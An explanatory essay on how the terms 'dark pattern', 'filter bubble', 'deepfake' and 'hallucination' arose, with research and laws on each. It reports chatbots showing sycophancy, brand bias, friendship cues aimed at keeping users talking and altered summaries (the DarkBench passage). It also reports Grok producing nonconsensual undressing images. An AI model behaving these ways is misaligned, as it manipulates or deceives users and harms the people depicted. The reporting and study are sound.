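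Because of the words "substantial effect", whether a company intended to mislead users is mostly not decisive. According to Freshfields, California's regulations treat intent as one factor, and an interface may count as a dark pattern if the company knows that it impairs users' choices and does not change it. Under Colorado's rules, a company cannot defend a design solely on the grounds that everyone else uses it. These are privacy laws, so they do not help someone who has paid for a subscription by mistake.

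The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, goes beyond privacy. Article 25 covers the design of platforms' interfaces. Recital 67, in the act's explanatory preamble, describes dark patterns as practices that distort or impair people's ability to make free and informed choices, "either on purpose or in effect".

Even so, use of the term was still changing in 2022, when it was both a design term and a legal one. Sheidlower's message that April was a reply to another member of the mailing list, who had submitted "dark patterns" as a legal phrase, citing a law firm's article about California. Sheidlower said he thought of it as a term from design.

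In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could already act against dark patterns under its existing authority over unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2022 its staff published *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a report on designs that trick or manipulate people, intentionally or not, into choices they would not otherwise make. The commission later accused BetterHelp, an online counselling service, of making broad privacy promises in large type while linking to its actual, weaker policy in small, faint print.

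The FTC's largest case was against Amazon, over its Prime subscription. The commission alleged that Amazon had enrolled about 35 million people without their proper consent and made it hard for them to leave, a pattern known as a roach motel. Amazon's internal documents often referred to "accidental" sign-ups, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Amazon settled on 25 September 2025, the second day of a trial that the parties had expected to last thirty days (Alston & Bird, 2025). It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, up to $51 for each eligible customer (Fortune, 2025). Storyboard18's *Amazon agrees to $2.5 billion FTC settlement over Prime ‘dark patterns’* (2025) reports that the company denied wrongdoing but accepted stricter rules for its subscriptions.

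It is hard to tell how much the term contributed to this result. The FTC used "dark patterns" in its complaint but obtained the penalty under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, an existing law on online sales. The name may have helped earlier by giving campaigners and officials a common description of what Amazon was doing. EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices Identified Years Ago* (2025) notes that consumer groups had drawn attention to the same practices more than four years before the settlement.

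On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a much more specific ban. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) explains that the Digital Fairness Act would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. An annex lists 52 practices that would always be illegal and gives ten examples of dark patterns. Several resemble tricks on Brignull's site. According to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026), they include pre-ticked boxes, extra items in the basket and buttons that make people say "I don't like good deals" to unsubscribe. False claims that stock is running out would also be illegal. That ban would not cover true claims, so the Commission draws the line more narrowly than Mathur and colleagues did. Companies could face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide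 turnover.

The proposal treats addictive design differently, and would let companies keep features such as endless scrolling as long as users could turn them off. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, called this a "historic mistake" in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. Her objection has some force, since a default that favours the company unless the user finds how to change it is itself a classic dark pattern. The Parliament and the member states have yet to agree their positions, and there is no date for adoption.

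### From "dark" to "deceptive"

As legislators were adopting "dark pattern", Brignull replaced it with "deceptive pattern" and moved his site from darkpatterns.org to deceptive.design. Deceptive Patterns' *About us* page attributes the change to advice from the World Wide Web Foundation's Tech Policy Design Lab, and says the aim was to avoid negative associations and harmful stereotypes. The objection is to using "dark" to mean "bad". Brignull wrote in his book that he would have chosen the name more carefully if he had known how popular it would become.

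Lawmakers have not followed him, and the Digital Fairness Act still refers to dark patterns. Brignull expected this because EU law had already defined the old term, and American lawyers would be wary of the new one, since "deceptive" has a narrow technical meaning in federal law. He also lists rival names, such as "harmful online choice architecture", which the UK's competition regulator uses, and "sludge", for designs that obstruct people.

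The new name has its own problem, because many dark patterns deceive nobody. Someone who has to phone a company to cancel a subscription knows what is happening. Mathur and colleagues classed hard-to-cancel subscriptions as restricting choice and hiding information, but not as deceptive. Brignull accepts this, and uses "deceptive or manipulative pattern" when he works with lawyers. "Dark pattern" is vague enough to cover all of these designs, which is probably partly why it has lasted.

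### Dark patterns in chatbots

A chatbot can influence people through what it writes as well as through buttons and menus. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *DarkBench* to measure this. They adapted three kinds of dark pattern from earlier research and added three for language models. For each kind, they wrote prompts meant to provoke it and had language models generate more, for a total of 660. They gave each prompt once to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Three language models, sometimes judging their own replies, then assessed whether each of the 9,240 replies contained the dark pattern its prompt was meant to provoke.

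| Category | What the judges looked for | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it | 79% |
| User retention | Encouraging a sense of friendship with the user | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing misinformation, criminal advice or similar | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Implying that the chatbot is a person or has feelings | 35% |
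| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Bending the truth to suit the user's opinions | 13% |

On average, 48% of replies contained a dark pattern, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The researchers designed the prompts to elicit dark patterns, so these figures don't measure how often they appear in ordinary chatbot replies. The models were also tested without the hidden instructions that companies add to their chatbots, and developers have since replaced all 14 models. The judging was not entirely neutral, because Google's Gemini, one of the three judges, was more lenient than the other two about brand bias in Gemini's own replies.

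Some of the categories fit the term better than others. Ranking the chatbot maker's products first, or having the chatbot pretend to be a friend so that a lonely user keeps talking, resembles the tricks that Brignull collected. So does sycophancy, which 42 state attorneys general have also called a dark pattern. Harmful generation fits less well, because a user who asks for criminal advice and gets it has not been tricked. A distorted summary may well mislead the user, but it brings the company no obvious benefit. The cause may simply be that the model is bad at summarising, which Brignull would have called an antipattern in 2010.

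Kran and colleagues go further than their evidence when they write that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, because they scored replies, which do not show what anyone intended. They found that models from the same company had similar scores, with all of Anthropic's between 30% and 36% and all of Google's between 48% and 56%. They suggest that this may reflect each company's values and policies, but also that models from one company probably share training data and methods, which could make their scores similar without anyone intending it.

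## Filter bubble

A filter bubble is the selection of news, search results and posts that a person sees online when software chooses them by predicting what that person will click on. The American activist Eli Pariser coined the term. A 2010 quotation in the *filter bubble* entry of Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, credits him and describes a filter bubble as "a special sort of echo chamber". His book *The Filter Bubble* came out in 2011. In an interview that May with The Marginalian (2011), he defined a filter bubble as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", which filters at companies such as Facebook and Google build separately for each user.

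Diggit Magazine's *Filter Bubble* summarises what Pariser thought was new about the filter bubble. People who watch Fox News have chosen the channel, and they share it with a large audience that knows it is partisan. In a filter bubble, each person is alone, does not notice the filtering and did not choose it. The term therefore makes a causal claim, that personalisation narrows what people see without their choice or knowledge.

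If Pariser was right, people could not easily have found this harm by comparing experiences, the way the women at Cornell did, because they couldn't see the search results they weren't shown. The name therefore came from an observer's theory, which researchers had to test afterwards.

### Earlier names, for bubbles that people choose

In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, described a "Daily Me", a virtual newspaper made to fit one reader's tastes. He meant it as a convenience, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in *Republic.com* (2001) that citizens who each read their own Daily Me would end up in echo chambers, hearing mostly their own opinions. In *Infotopia* (2006), Sunstein added the term "information cocoon" for situations where people hear only what they have chosen and what comforts them.

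In Negroponte's and Sunstein's accounts, readers choose what they see, while in Pariser's the software chooses for them. If software narrows people's reading without telling them, a notice and an off switch might be enough of a remedy, but neither would help someone who wants to read only what she agrees with. The public soon stopped making this distinction. Word Spy also quotes someone who wrote in 2011 of living in a "self-selected filter bubble", which is a contradiction by Pariser's definition.

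### Do people get different results?

Pariser gave the example of searches for "Tahrir Square" during the Egyptian revolution, which showed some people news of the protests and others links to travel agencies. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) examined how common such differences were, using data from 2012 and 2013. The researchers paid 200 Google users and 100 Bing users in the United States to run the same 80 searches. Whenever a participant searched, two new accounts ran the same search at the same time. Any differences between the new accounts' results had to be noise, caused for example by updates to the search index. The researchers counted differences between the participant's results and those of the new accounts as personalisation only to the extent that they exceeded this noise.

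By this measure, Google personalised 11.7% of results on average and Bing 15.8%. The top results varied less than those further down. Most of Google's personalisation was based on location, so people who searched for a chain of shops got their local branches. But "greece" and "human rights" were also among the ten most personalised Google searches, and "tax cuts" and "abortion" were among Bing's.

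To find out what caused the differences, the researchers created accounts that varied in one respect at a time, such as age, sex, income or browsing history, and had them run 120 searches a day for 30 days. Only the user's location and being logged in made a measurable difference. Within two years of Pariser's book, then, researchers looking for search results tailored to people's interests had mostly found results tailored to their location. The invented browsing histories may have been too thin to trigger effects that a real person's would, and search engines have changed a great deal since.

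### Does personalisation narrow what people see?

Two people can get different results without either set being narrow. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) describes a test of how varied the stories and outlets on Google News were, and reports no strong evidence of a filter bubble.

Facebook feeds look more lopsided. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on every active adult user in the United States in 2020. Facebook's own software estimated the political leanings of users, and of the friends, pages and groups whose posts they saw. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded sources and only 14.7% from sources on the other side, but only 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Political posts made up about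 7% of the median user's feed, so much of the content from like-minded sources may have been nonpolitical, such as a relative's holiday photographs.

These figures don't show whether users or the algorithm did the narrowing. People choose their Facebook friends, and friends tend to agree with each other offline too. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites research that attributes some, but not most, of the like-minded content on Facebook to the algorithm. On that evidence, Sunstein's terms fit Facebook better than Pariser's.

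*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) reports conflicting findings about filter bubbles on YouTube. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 automated accounts that imitated people of different political leanings, and found a filter bubble, most clearly for right-leaning accounts. Ledwich and Zaitsev examined recommendations among 800 political channels and found that YouTube favoured mainstream and politically neutral material. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. According to Liu and colleagues, Ledwich and Zaitsev did not observe how recommendations change with a user's viewing history, so they could not have detected a bubble built from that history. Liu and colleagues also describe the effect in Haroon's study as modest.

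### Does a narrower feed change beliefs?

Nyhan and colleagues also ran an experiment on 23,377 consenting Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the presidential election. For a random half, Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed. The share of such posts fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Posts from sources on the other political side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because politically mixed sources filled more of the space. People who saw fewer like-minded posts were more likely to click on, like or share the ones they did see.

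The participants' opinions did not measurably change on any of the eight measures the researchers had chosen in advance, which included dislike of the other party, how extreme people's views were and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on every measure (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). Meta, Facebook's owner, took part in the research but could not block publication.

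Liu and colleagues tried the reverse in their YouTube experiments, making recommendations more one-sided. They recruited 8,883 people for four studies and built a site that looked like YouTube. In three of the studies, each person saw an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next from four real YouTube recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. Some people got recommendations split evenly between the last video's side and the other side, while the rest got three from the last video's side and one from the other.

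The slanted lists changed what people watched. Liberals' choices were 6 percentage points more liberal than with balanced lists, and conservatives' choices were 12 points less liberal. Picking at random would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so people may have watched more of one side mainly because there was more of it on the list. Few attitudes changed. The largest significant shift that the algorithm caused was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, among moderates in one of the minimum-wage studies who had started with a conservative video. The fourth study tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations become steadily more extreme. People who watched increasingly extreme videos ended up with similar opinions to people whose videos stayed at one level.

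The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and the recommendations were not based on anyone's viewing history. The experiments therefore show that a single session of slanted recommendations has little effect, but they do not test Pariser's claim about a filter that learns from a person over years.

The feed algorithm on X, formerly Twitter, did change political opinions. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users in 2023 to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions in a conservative direction, including on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. The effects were small, at 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, according to PsyPost. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable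 effect because, according to the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, users kept following the accounts the algorithm had introduced them to.

The X result makes the null result on Facebook less reassuring, because Nyhan and colleagues tested only a reduction in content from like-minded sources, on people who had used Facebook's algorithm for years. But it doesn't show a filter bubble. If X had been giving people more of what they already believed, liberals should have become more liberal. Instead, the algorithm was more likely to show conservative posts than liberal ones, and average opinion became more conservative. A shared slant like this is closer to the old complaint that newspapers are biased.

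How angry a feed makes people may matter more than whose opinions it contains. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain on a separate X experiment, run during the 2024 election, said that changing a feed's ideological mix often does little, while reducing its hostility has a measurable effect.

Researchers have only begun to test chatbots for filter bubbles. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Sharma, Liao and Xiao had people research controversial topics with either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot. The chatbot users asked more one-sided questions, especially when the chatbot's answers favored their opinion. Because the users wrote the questions, this is closer to an echo chamber than to a filter bubble, although a chatbot that favors its user's opinion makes the two harder to tell apart. The study did not test chatbots that remember months of conversation and adapt to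 it.

### A name ahead of its evidence

The term was widely used well before most of these experiments. By 2019, people had blamed filter bubbles for the spread of fake news during the Brexit referendum, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had warned graduating students about them. *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (2019) mentions both and cites six works that dispute the size of the effect or question the evidence for it. *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test* (2025) calls Pariser's hypothesis "infamous".

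One reason the term spread may be that part of it is easy to confirm. Anyone can put two phones side by side and see different feeds. That is evidence of personalisation, but it doesn't establish that the feeds are narrow or that the software made them so, which the name also implies. Nor does it establish that this polarises voters, as many people add.

Defenders of the term have good replies. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* suggests that the experiments may have come too late, since switching an algorithm off cannot show what it did when people first joined. YouTube also changed its recommendations in 2019, after much criticism, so later studies may have tested a system that the term had helped to improve. And the small share of Facebook users with the most like-minded feeds, 20.6%, would still be over 45 million of the 231 million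 Americans who used the site each month.

Pariser also objected to more than polarisation. In an article excerpted as *The Filter Bubble*, he asked companies to make it clear when they were personalising and to let people adjust their own filters. A person can reasonably want that even if her feed never changes her vote. This defence of Pariser seems right, but it supports a smaller claim than the one that made the term famous.

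### Regulatory uptake

The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a US bill named after Pariser's book, mostly follows the smaller claim. Senator John Thune and others introduced it in 2019, nine years after the term was coined. In The Verge, Robertson (2019) accused the sponsors of describing provisions that the bill did not contain, and called it an example of how "badly defined buzzwords" get in the way of fixing the internet's problems.

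The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024 as part of the Kids Online Safety Act, but the larger bill stalled in the House, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). Senators reintroduced it in 2025, and a committee approved an amended version on 5 August 2026. On 30 September, Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass it without a formal vote, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*. In November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general were still urging Congress to pass it.

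The U.S. Senate's *KOSA 2025* (2025), as introduced, uses "filter bubble" only in a heading. Its provisions concern an "opaque algorithm", which ranks content using data about users that they did not expressly provide for that purpose. A platform with such an algorithm would have to tell users about it and let them switch easily to one that uses only information such as their search terms and the accounts they follow. It could not charge them more for switching.

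Those provisions apply whether or not a feed is narrow. A user who follows only people she agrees with could switch off the opaque algorithm and see only their posts. The alternative algorithm could still use her approximate location, the main basis for personalisation that Hannák and colleagues found. The bill also defines a platform as a service that mainly hosts material from its users, which would probably exclude Google Search, one of Pariser's main examples.

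The European Union enacted similar duties in 2022 without using Pariser's term. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use and any options people have for changing them. Under Article 38, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling.

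China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, also require companies to let users turn personalisation off. In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies launched a campaign against "information cocoons", telling platforms to vary their recommendations and to stop pushing very similar content at people to keep them hooked. The phrase is Sunstein's, but the agencies used it for something algorithms do to people, which is Pariser's idea. Unlike the American and European provisions, the campaign directly addressed the narrow range of content people are shown. That requires someone to judge how much variety is enough, and the Cyberspace Administration is also China's internet censor.

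## Deepfake

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI to show convincingly something that never happened. The term comes from "deepfakes", the username of a man who put actresses' faces into pornographic videos, whereas Brignull and Pariser coined their terms to criticise what companies were doing.

### From username to noun

In late 2017 a user of the discussion site Reddit who called himself "deepfakes" was posting pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. His name combined "fake" with "deep learning", a way of training software on large numbers of examples. The software learned an actress's face from photographs, then generated that face with the expressions of the performer in an existing video. According to the BBC's *Reddit bans deepfake porn videos*, a good result took about 500 photographs.

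Samantha Cole, a journalist at Vice's technology site Motherboard, reported on him on 11 December 2017. The entry *deepfake* (2026), on the etymology site Wordorigins, traces how the name was used after that. On 13 December, someone on Twitter linked to Cole's article with the hashtag #DeepFake. In January, Complex (2018) noted that people on the forum were already using "deepfake" for the videos themselves. Cole used it as an ordinary noun on 24 January, and the New York Times explained it to readers on 5 March.

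Sources disagree about when the man's fans got their own forum. Timothy Anderson of Stanford University gives 2 November 2017. Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) reports that fans opened it in the weeks after Motherboard found him in December, and that he had posted until then on an older forum called CelebFakes. In *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023), the earliest archived posts found date from 14 December. The archive is incomplete, so November is possible, but December seems more likely. The username is at least some weeks older than Cole's report, but the firmest date available for the coinage is 11 December.

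In January 2018 a different Reddit user released FakeApp, which could swap a face at the press of a button. The forum grew to about 90,000 subscribers. Vice's *The Toxic Online Culture of AI-Assisted Porn* describes how its users first made fakes of celebrities, then of their high-school girlfriends and other private people. Reddit closed the forum on 7 February, after Twitter, Pornhub, Discord and the image host Gfycat had announced their own bans. A successor site opened eight days later.

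### A name from the man who made the videos

The women in the Reddit videos had no say in the name "deepfake", unlike the women at Cornell, who chose the term "sexual harassment" themselves. "Deepfake" refers to the software and to the footage being false, but not to sex or consent.

The word "deepfake" fits any faked footage, which probably drew attention away from the women harmed. Journalists and lawyers could apply it to dangers that interested them more, and they did so almost at once. Engadget published *Fake porn is the new fake news, and the internet isn't ready* in January 2018. Rolling Stone's *Face-Swapping Porn* had the subtitle "How a Creepy Internet Trend Could Threaten Democracy". In February the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron wrote on the blog Lawfare that deepfakes were a looming crisis for national security, democracy and privacy, in that order. Later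 that year, in Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, Cole complained that the media had concentrated on possible political hoaxes and needed to focus on the women harmed. By 2020 MIT Technology Review was presenting its favourite examples of the technology, some of them humorous or mundane.

The kind of deepfakes people requested had changed much less. Timmerman and colleagues studied the successor site's market, where users commissioned deepfakes, and found that 98.5% of the demand was for nonconsensual pornography. The site existed to host such material, so the figure can't represent everyone who makes deepfakes, but the site was also the largest deepfake community they could find.

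The name also misdescribes the harm of pornographic deepfakes. "Fake" implies that the harm comes from deception, as it does with a forged political speech, where a caption reading "this is fake" would protect voters. But a woman whose face is in a pornographic video can suffer even if no one is fooled. Cole wrote in her first report that the Gal Gadot video would not fool anyone who looked closely, so such a caption would do little for Gadot.

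Still, the word "deepfake" must have helped bring about Reddit's ban, because it was short and strange and journalists enjoyed explaining it. Reddit had tolerated CelebFakes, a forum where people pasted celebrities' faces onto pornographic photographs, for about seven years. Within two months of Cole's first report, it closed both CelebFakes and the deepfakes forum on the same day, under the same new rule.

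It is hard to say how much the name helped, because the technology was also new, and videos that anyone could make with an app were more alarming than edited photos. The catchy name seems to have brought pressure on websites to act, but they wrote their bans in older language about consent. Reddit's rule was against "involuntary pornography", including faked depictions. Jezebel's *'Deepfake' Pornography Has Been Banned From Reddit* reports that Pornhub cited its rules on "nonconsensual content or revenge porn" and that Twitter referred to intimate media distributed without the subject's consent. The publicity did not bring quick protection either. A year later, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019), even Scarlett Johansson said she could not fight the videos.

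### Rival names

"Image-based sexual abuse" is one of the better names for what happened to these women, and it is slightly older than "deepfake". The British law professors Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley proposed it for making or sharing private sexual images of people without their consent, partly to replace "revenge porn". The name classes the act with other sexual abuse, and it covers forgeries as well as real photographs, such as one leaked by a former boyfriend. "Non-consensual intimate imagery", often shortened to NCII, covers much the same acts in more neutral language, which may be why companies and legislators like it. Neither name covers a cloned voice used to defraud a pensioner or a forged speech by a politician.

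"Synthetic media" describes only the technique, so it applies equally to abuse and to a film studio making an actor look younger. The term suits companies that sell the software, but a person who has been harmed can't use it to name the harm.

Britt Paris and Joan Donovan used "cheapfake" in a 2019 report for Data & Society to describe fakes that need no AI. In a well-known example from that year, a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, was slowed down to make her sound drunk. The seven years of CelebFakes show that sexual fakes did not need AI either, so a law that covers only AI-made fakes will miss both kinds.

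### The liar's dividend

Once people know that footage can be faked, someone caught on camera can claim the footage is fake. Chesney and Citron called the benefit of such a lie the "liar's dividend". The liar needs only an audience that has heard of deepfakes, so publicity about them could make the problem worse.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether the dividend exists. In five survey experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politician. In some, the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. Such a claim could work by making people unsure what was true or by rallying supporters against the politician's opponents, and the researchers wrote versions of the claim for each.

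Both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician, among different partisan groups, more than apologising or staying silent did. They worked against written reports of a scandal but were largely ineffective against video. This is nearly the reverse of the original fear that deepfakes would let people deny what a camera had recorded. The claims did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

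The dividend is real, but in these experiments it owed little to deepfakes, since politicians could call a newspaper story false long before 2017. But the researchers ran the experiments before convincing video generators were widely available, and viewers who have since seen many generated clips may be more willing to doubt a real one.

### The first laws

In December 2018, about a year after Cole's report, Senator Ben Sasse introduced a bill in the US Congress that used the term "deep fake." The bill did not pass. In June 2019, Texas enacted a law that made it a crime to create a "deep fake video" and distribute it within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result.

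Virginia extended its law against maliciously sharing nude images to cover faked ones, without using the word "deepfake". The change took effect in July 2019, two months before the Texas law. In October 2019, California passed one law on deceptive media about candidates and another that let people sue over faked sexual images of themselves, and neither used "deepfake" as its legal term. Women in these states therefore did not wait longer than politicians for a law, although the law that did adopt the word, in Texas, protected elections.

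### What counts as a "deep fake" or a "digital forgery"

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines a deep fake as a picture, sound recording or video made or altered with AI that resembles existing people, animals, things, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Anyone who uses AI professionally to make one must disclose that it is artificial. According to *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The firm also says the act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. That exemption presumably covers many people who make sexual fakes of someone they know.

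The European Commission (2026) published guidelines that July explaining the definition, which is very broad. The person or thing depicted need not exist, as long as it plausibly could, and the maker need not intend to deceive anyone. An AI-made picture that makes a product look better than it is counts as a deep fake, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Presumably, neither does political propaganda that nobody is meant to take for real. The Commission's examples also include footballers, podcast presenters, a politician, an influencer and a chief executive. None of the examples is sexual, although the word originated with sexual fakes. The guidelines do state elsewhere that labelling a non-consensual intimate image does not make it lawful.

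The main US federal law on deepfakes is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The D in "DOWN" stands for "Deepfakes", but the act's provisions use "digital forgery" instead. A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made with AI or other technology, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one. "Intimate" means roughly that the image exposes the genitals, pubic area, anus or a woman's nipples, or shows sexual activity. Publishing such a forgery of an adult without their consent is a crime if the publisher means to harm them or does harm them. Websites that host users' posts must remove such forgeries within 48 hours of a valid request. The act treats real intimate images in much the same way.

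Suppose that someone takes a teacher's photograph from her school's website and alters it.

| What the person makes | "Deep fake" (EU) | "Digital forgery" (US) |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic AI image of her in a bikini | Yes | No, because it exposes no intimate parts |
| A realistic AI image of her naked | Yes | Yes |
| An equally realistic naked image, made by hand without AI | No | Yes |
| The naked AI image, with a caption identifying it as AI-made | Yes, and the caption is what the act requires | Arguable, because the caption may give it away |
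| A realistic AI video of her, clothed, insulting her pupils | Yes | No |
| A naked cartoon of her | No | No |

Only the AI-generated nude without a caption clearly meets both definitions. The European definition is about deception by AI, so it covers the insulting video but not the handmade nude. The American one is about sexual exposure, so it covers the handmade nude but not the video. It still requires realism, a holdover from the idea of a fake, so a caption might help the person who made the image.

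EU rules on deception partly cover the handmade nude. The European Commission notes in its guidelines that the Digital Services Act lists marking deceptive fakes, made with any tool, among the measures that very large platforms may take to reduce risks. But viewers would learn from a mark only that the picture of the teacher was false.

### The Grok images

The bikini image became the typical deepfake in January 2026, when users of X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok was publishing the results on the same site. *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026), a report in South Africa's Sunday Times based on Reuters, describes realistic images of women in tiny bikinis, in degrading poses or covered in bruises, and of children in swimwear. The researcher Genevieve Oh estimated that Grok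 was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*.

Musk at first laughed the trend off. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and Britain, France and Italy opened investigations. Under this pressure, xAI announced restrictions on 14 January, including a block on editing pictures of real people to show them in bikinis or similar clothing. The US Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue those who make sexualised deepfakes of them, and sent it to the House. But in June, IBTimes UK published *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

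Legislators then turned from the people who make the images to the companies whose software makes them. Minnesota banned "nudification" apps and allowed victims to sue the providers. In July, xAI went to court to stop the law (Moon, 2026, *xAI is challenging a new Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps*). A court refused to block it, according to Sunil (2026, *New Minnesota law bans AI ‘nudification’ apps*). In October, gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026) reported that xAI had succeeded in blocking the law before it took effect. The two accounts conflict, so the law's status is uncertain.

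The EU added a ban to the AI Act on AI systems that produce realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Parliament approved it in June as part of a larger package, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December. A company that offers a general-purpose tool such as Grok breaks the law if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks adequate safeguards. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

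The timing makes Grok the most likely prompt for the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), though the preamble does not mention it and refers instead to the "widespread use" of such systems since the AI Act passed. The preamble calls the harm "non-consensual intimate material" and describes it as sexual violence and abuse, in particular against women. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) uses "nudification" in its headline. Both terms describe what someone does to the person in the picture, which "deepfake" does not. The wording also changes the test to whether that person consented, so a caption admitting that the image is AI-made is no defence under the new ban.

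But the ban would not cover many of the images that caused the outcry. The preamble excludes realistic pictures of partly naked people if they reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. Exposed buttocks count as intimate, so a small enough bikini might bring an image within the ban, but an ordinary bikini or bruises would not. The restrictions xAI announced in January went further than the later law, at least on bikinis.

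## Hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". One example is a citation to a court case that never took place. Unlike a deepfake, a hallucination can occur without anyone intending it. Computer scientists had been using the word for forty years before ChatGPT appeared, some for a fault and others for a useful technique.

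### A fault in text, a technique in images

The word's history in text processing goes back at least to John Tait's *Automatic summarising of English texts*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis of 1982. Tait had written a program that summarised short texts using stored predictions about what a text on a given topic would contain. An earlier program, FRUMP, sometimes found the content it was searching for in texts that said something else. Tait called this problem "the hallucination of matches" (quoted in Pearson, *Why “Hallucination”?*, 2024). He objected most to the lack of any warning, and thought it would probably be better for a program to produce no analysis and report that it could not process the text.

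Researchers in image processing used "hallucination" for something they wanted their programs to do. Eric Mjolsness wanted to clean up pictures of fingerprints so that computers could match them. In his 1985 thesis (1986, according to LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*), he first built a network that turned random input into clean, fingerprint-like patterns, and he called this stage "hallucination". He then adjusted the network so that it turned a smudged print into a similar but clean one. Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used the word in the same way in "Hallucinating Faces", a paper they presented in 2000 on enlarging small, blurred photographs. Their program filled in missing detail by adding pixels based on what faces usually look like, so the result could be convincing but inaccurate.

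The oldest sources Pearson found are the theses by Tait and Mjolsness. Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence “hallucinates”* traces the term further back, to models of biological neurons in the 1970s.

### From research papers to the dictionary

In 2015 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post that language models could "hallucinate" plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs. In a 2018 conference paper, researchers working with Google used "hallucination" for machine translations that had little to do with the original. They warned that even occasional hallucinations could make users lose trust in a system or give them false confidence in a very bad translation. Pearson's research shows that the post and the paper only revived the term, which Ben Zimmer, who writes about language for the Wall Street Journal, had traced to them.

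The public adopted the word soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By 10 January 2023 the New York Times was telling readers that AI researchers called a chatbot's untruths "hallucination". Grammarphobia's *Can a chatbot hallucinate?*, a post from May 2023, found the new sense in no standard dictionary. Cambridge Dictionary added it later that year and made "hallucinate" its word of 2023. The uptake lag from Tait's thesis to Cambridge's dictionary was 41 years, but for nearly all of that time few people outside computer science had seen a hallucination. Cambridge added the new sense less than a year after millions of people began using a chatbot that hallucinated.

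### What counts as a hallucination

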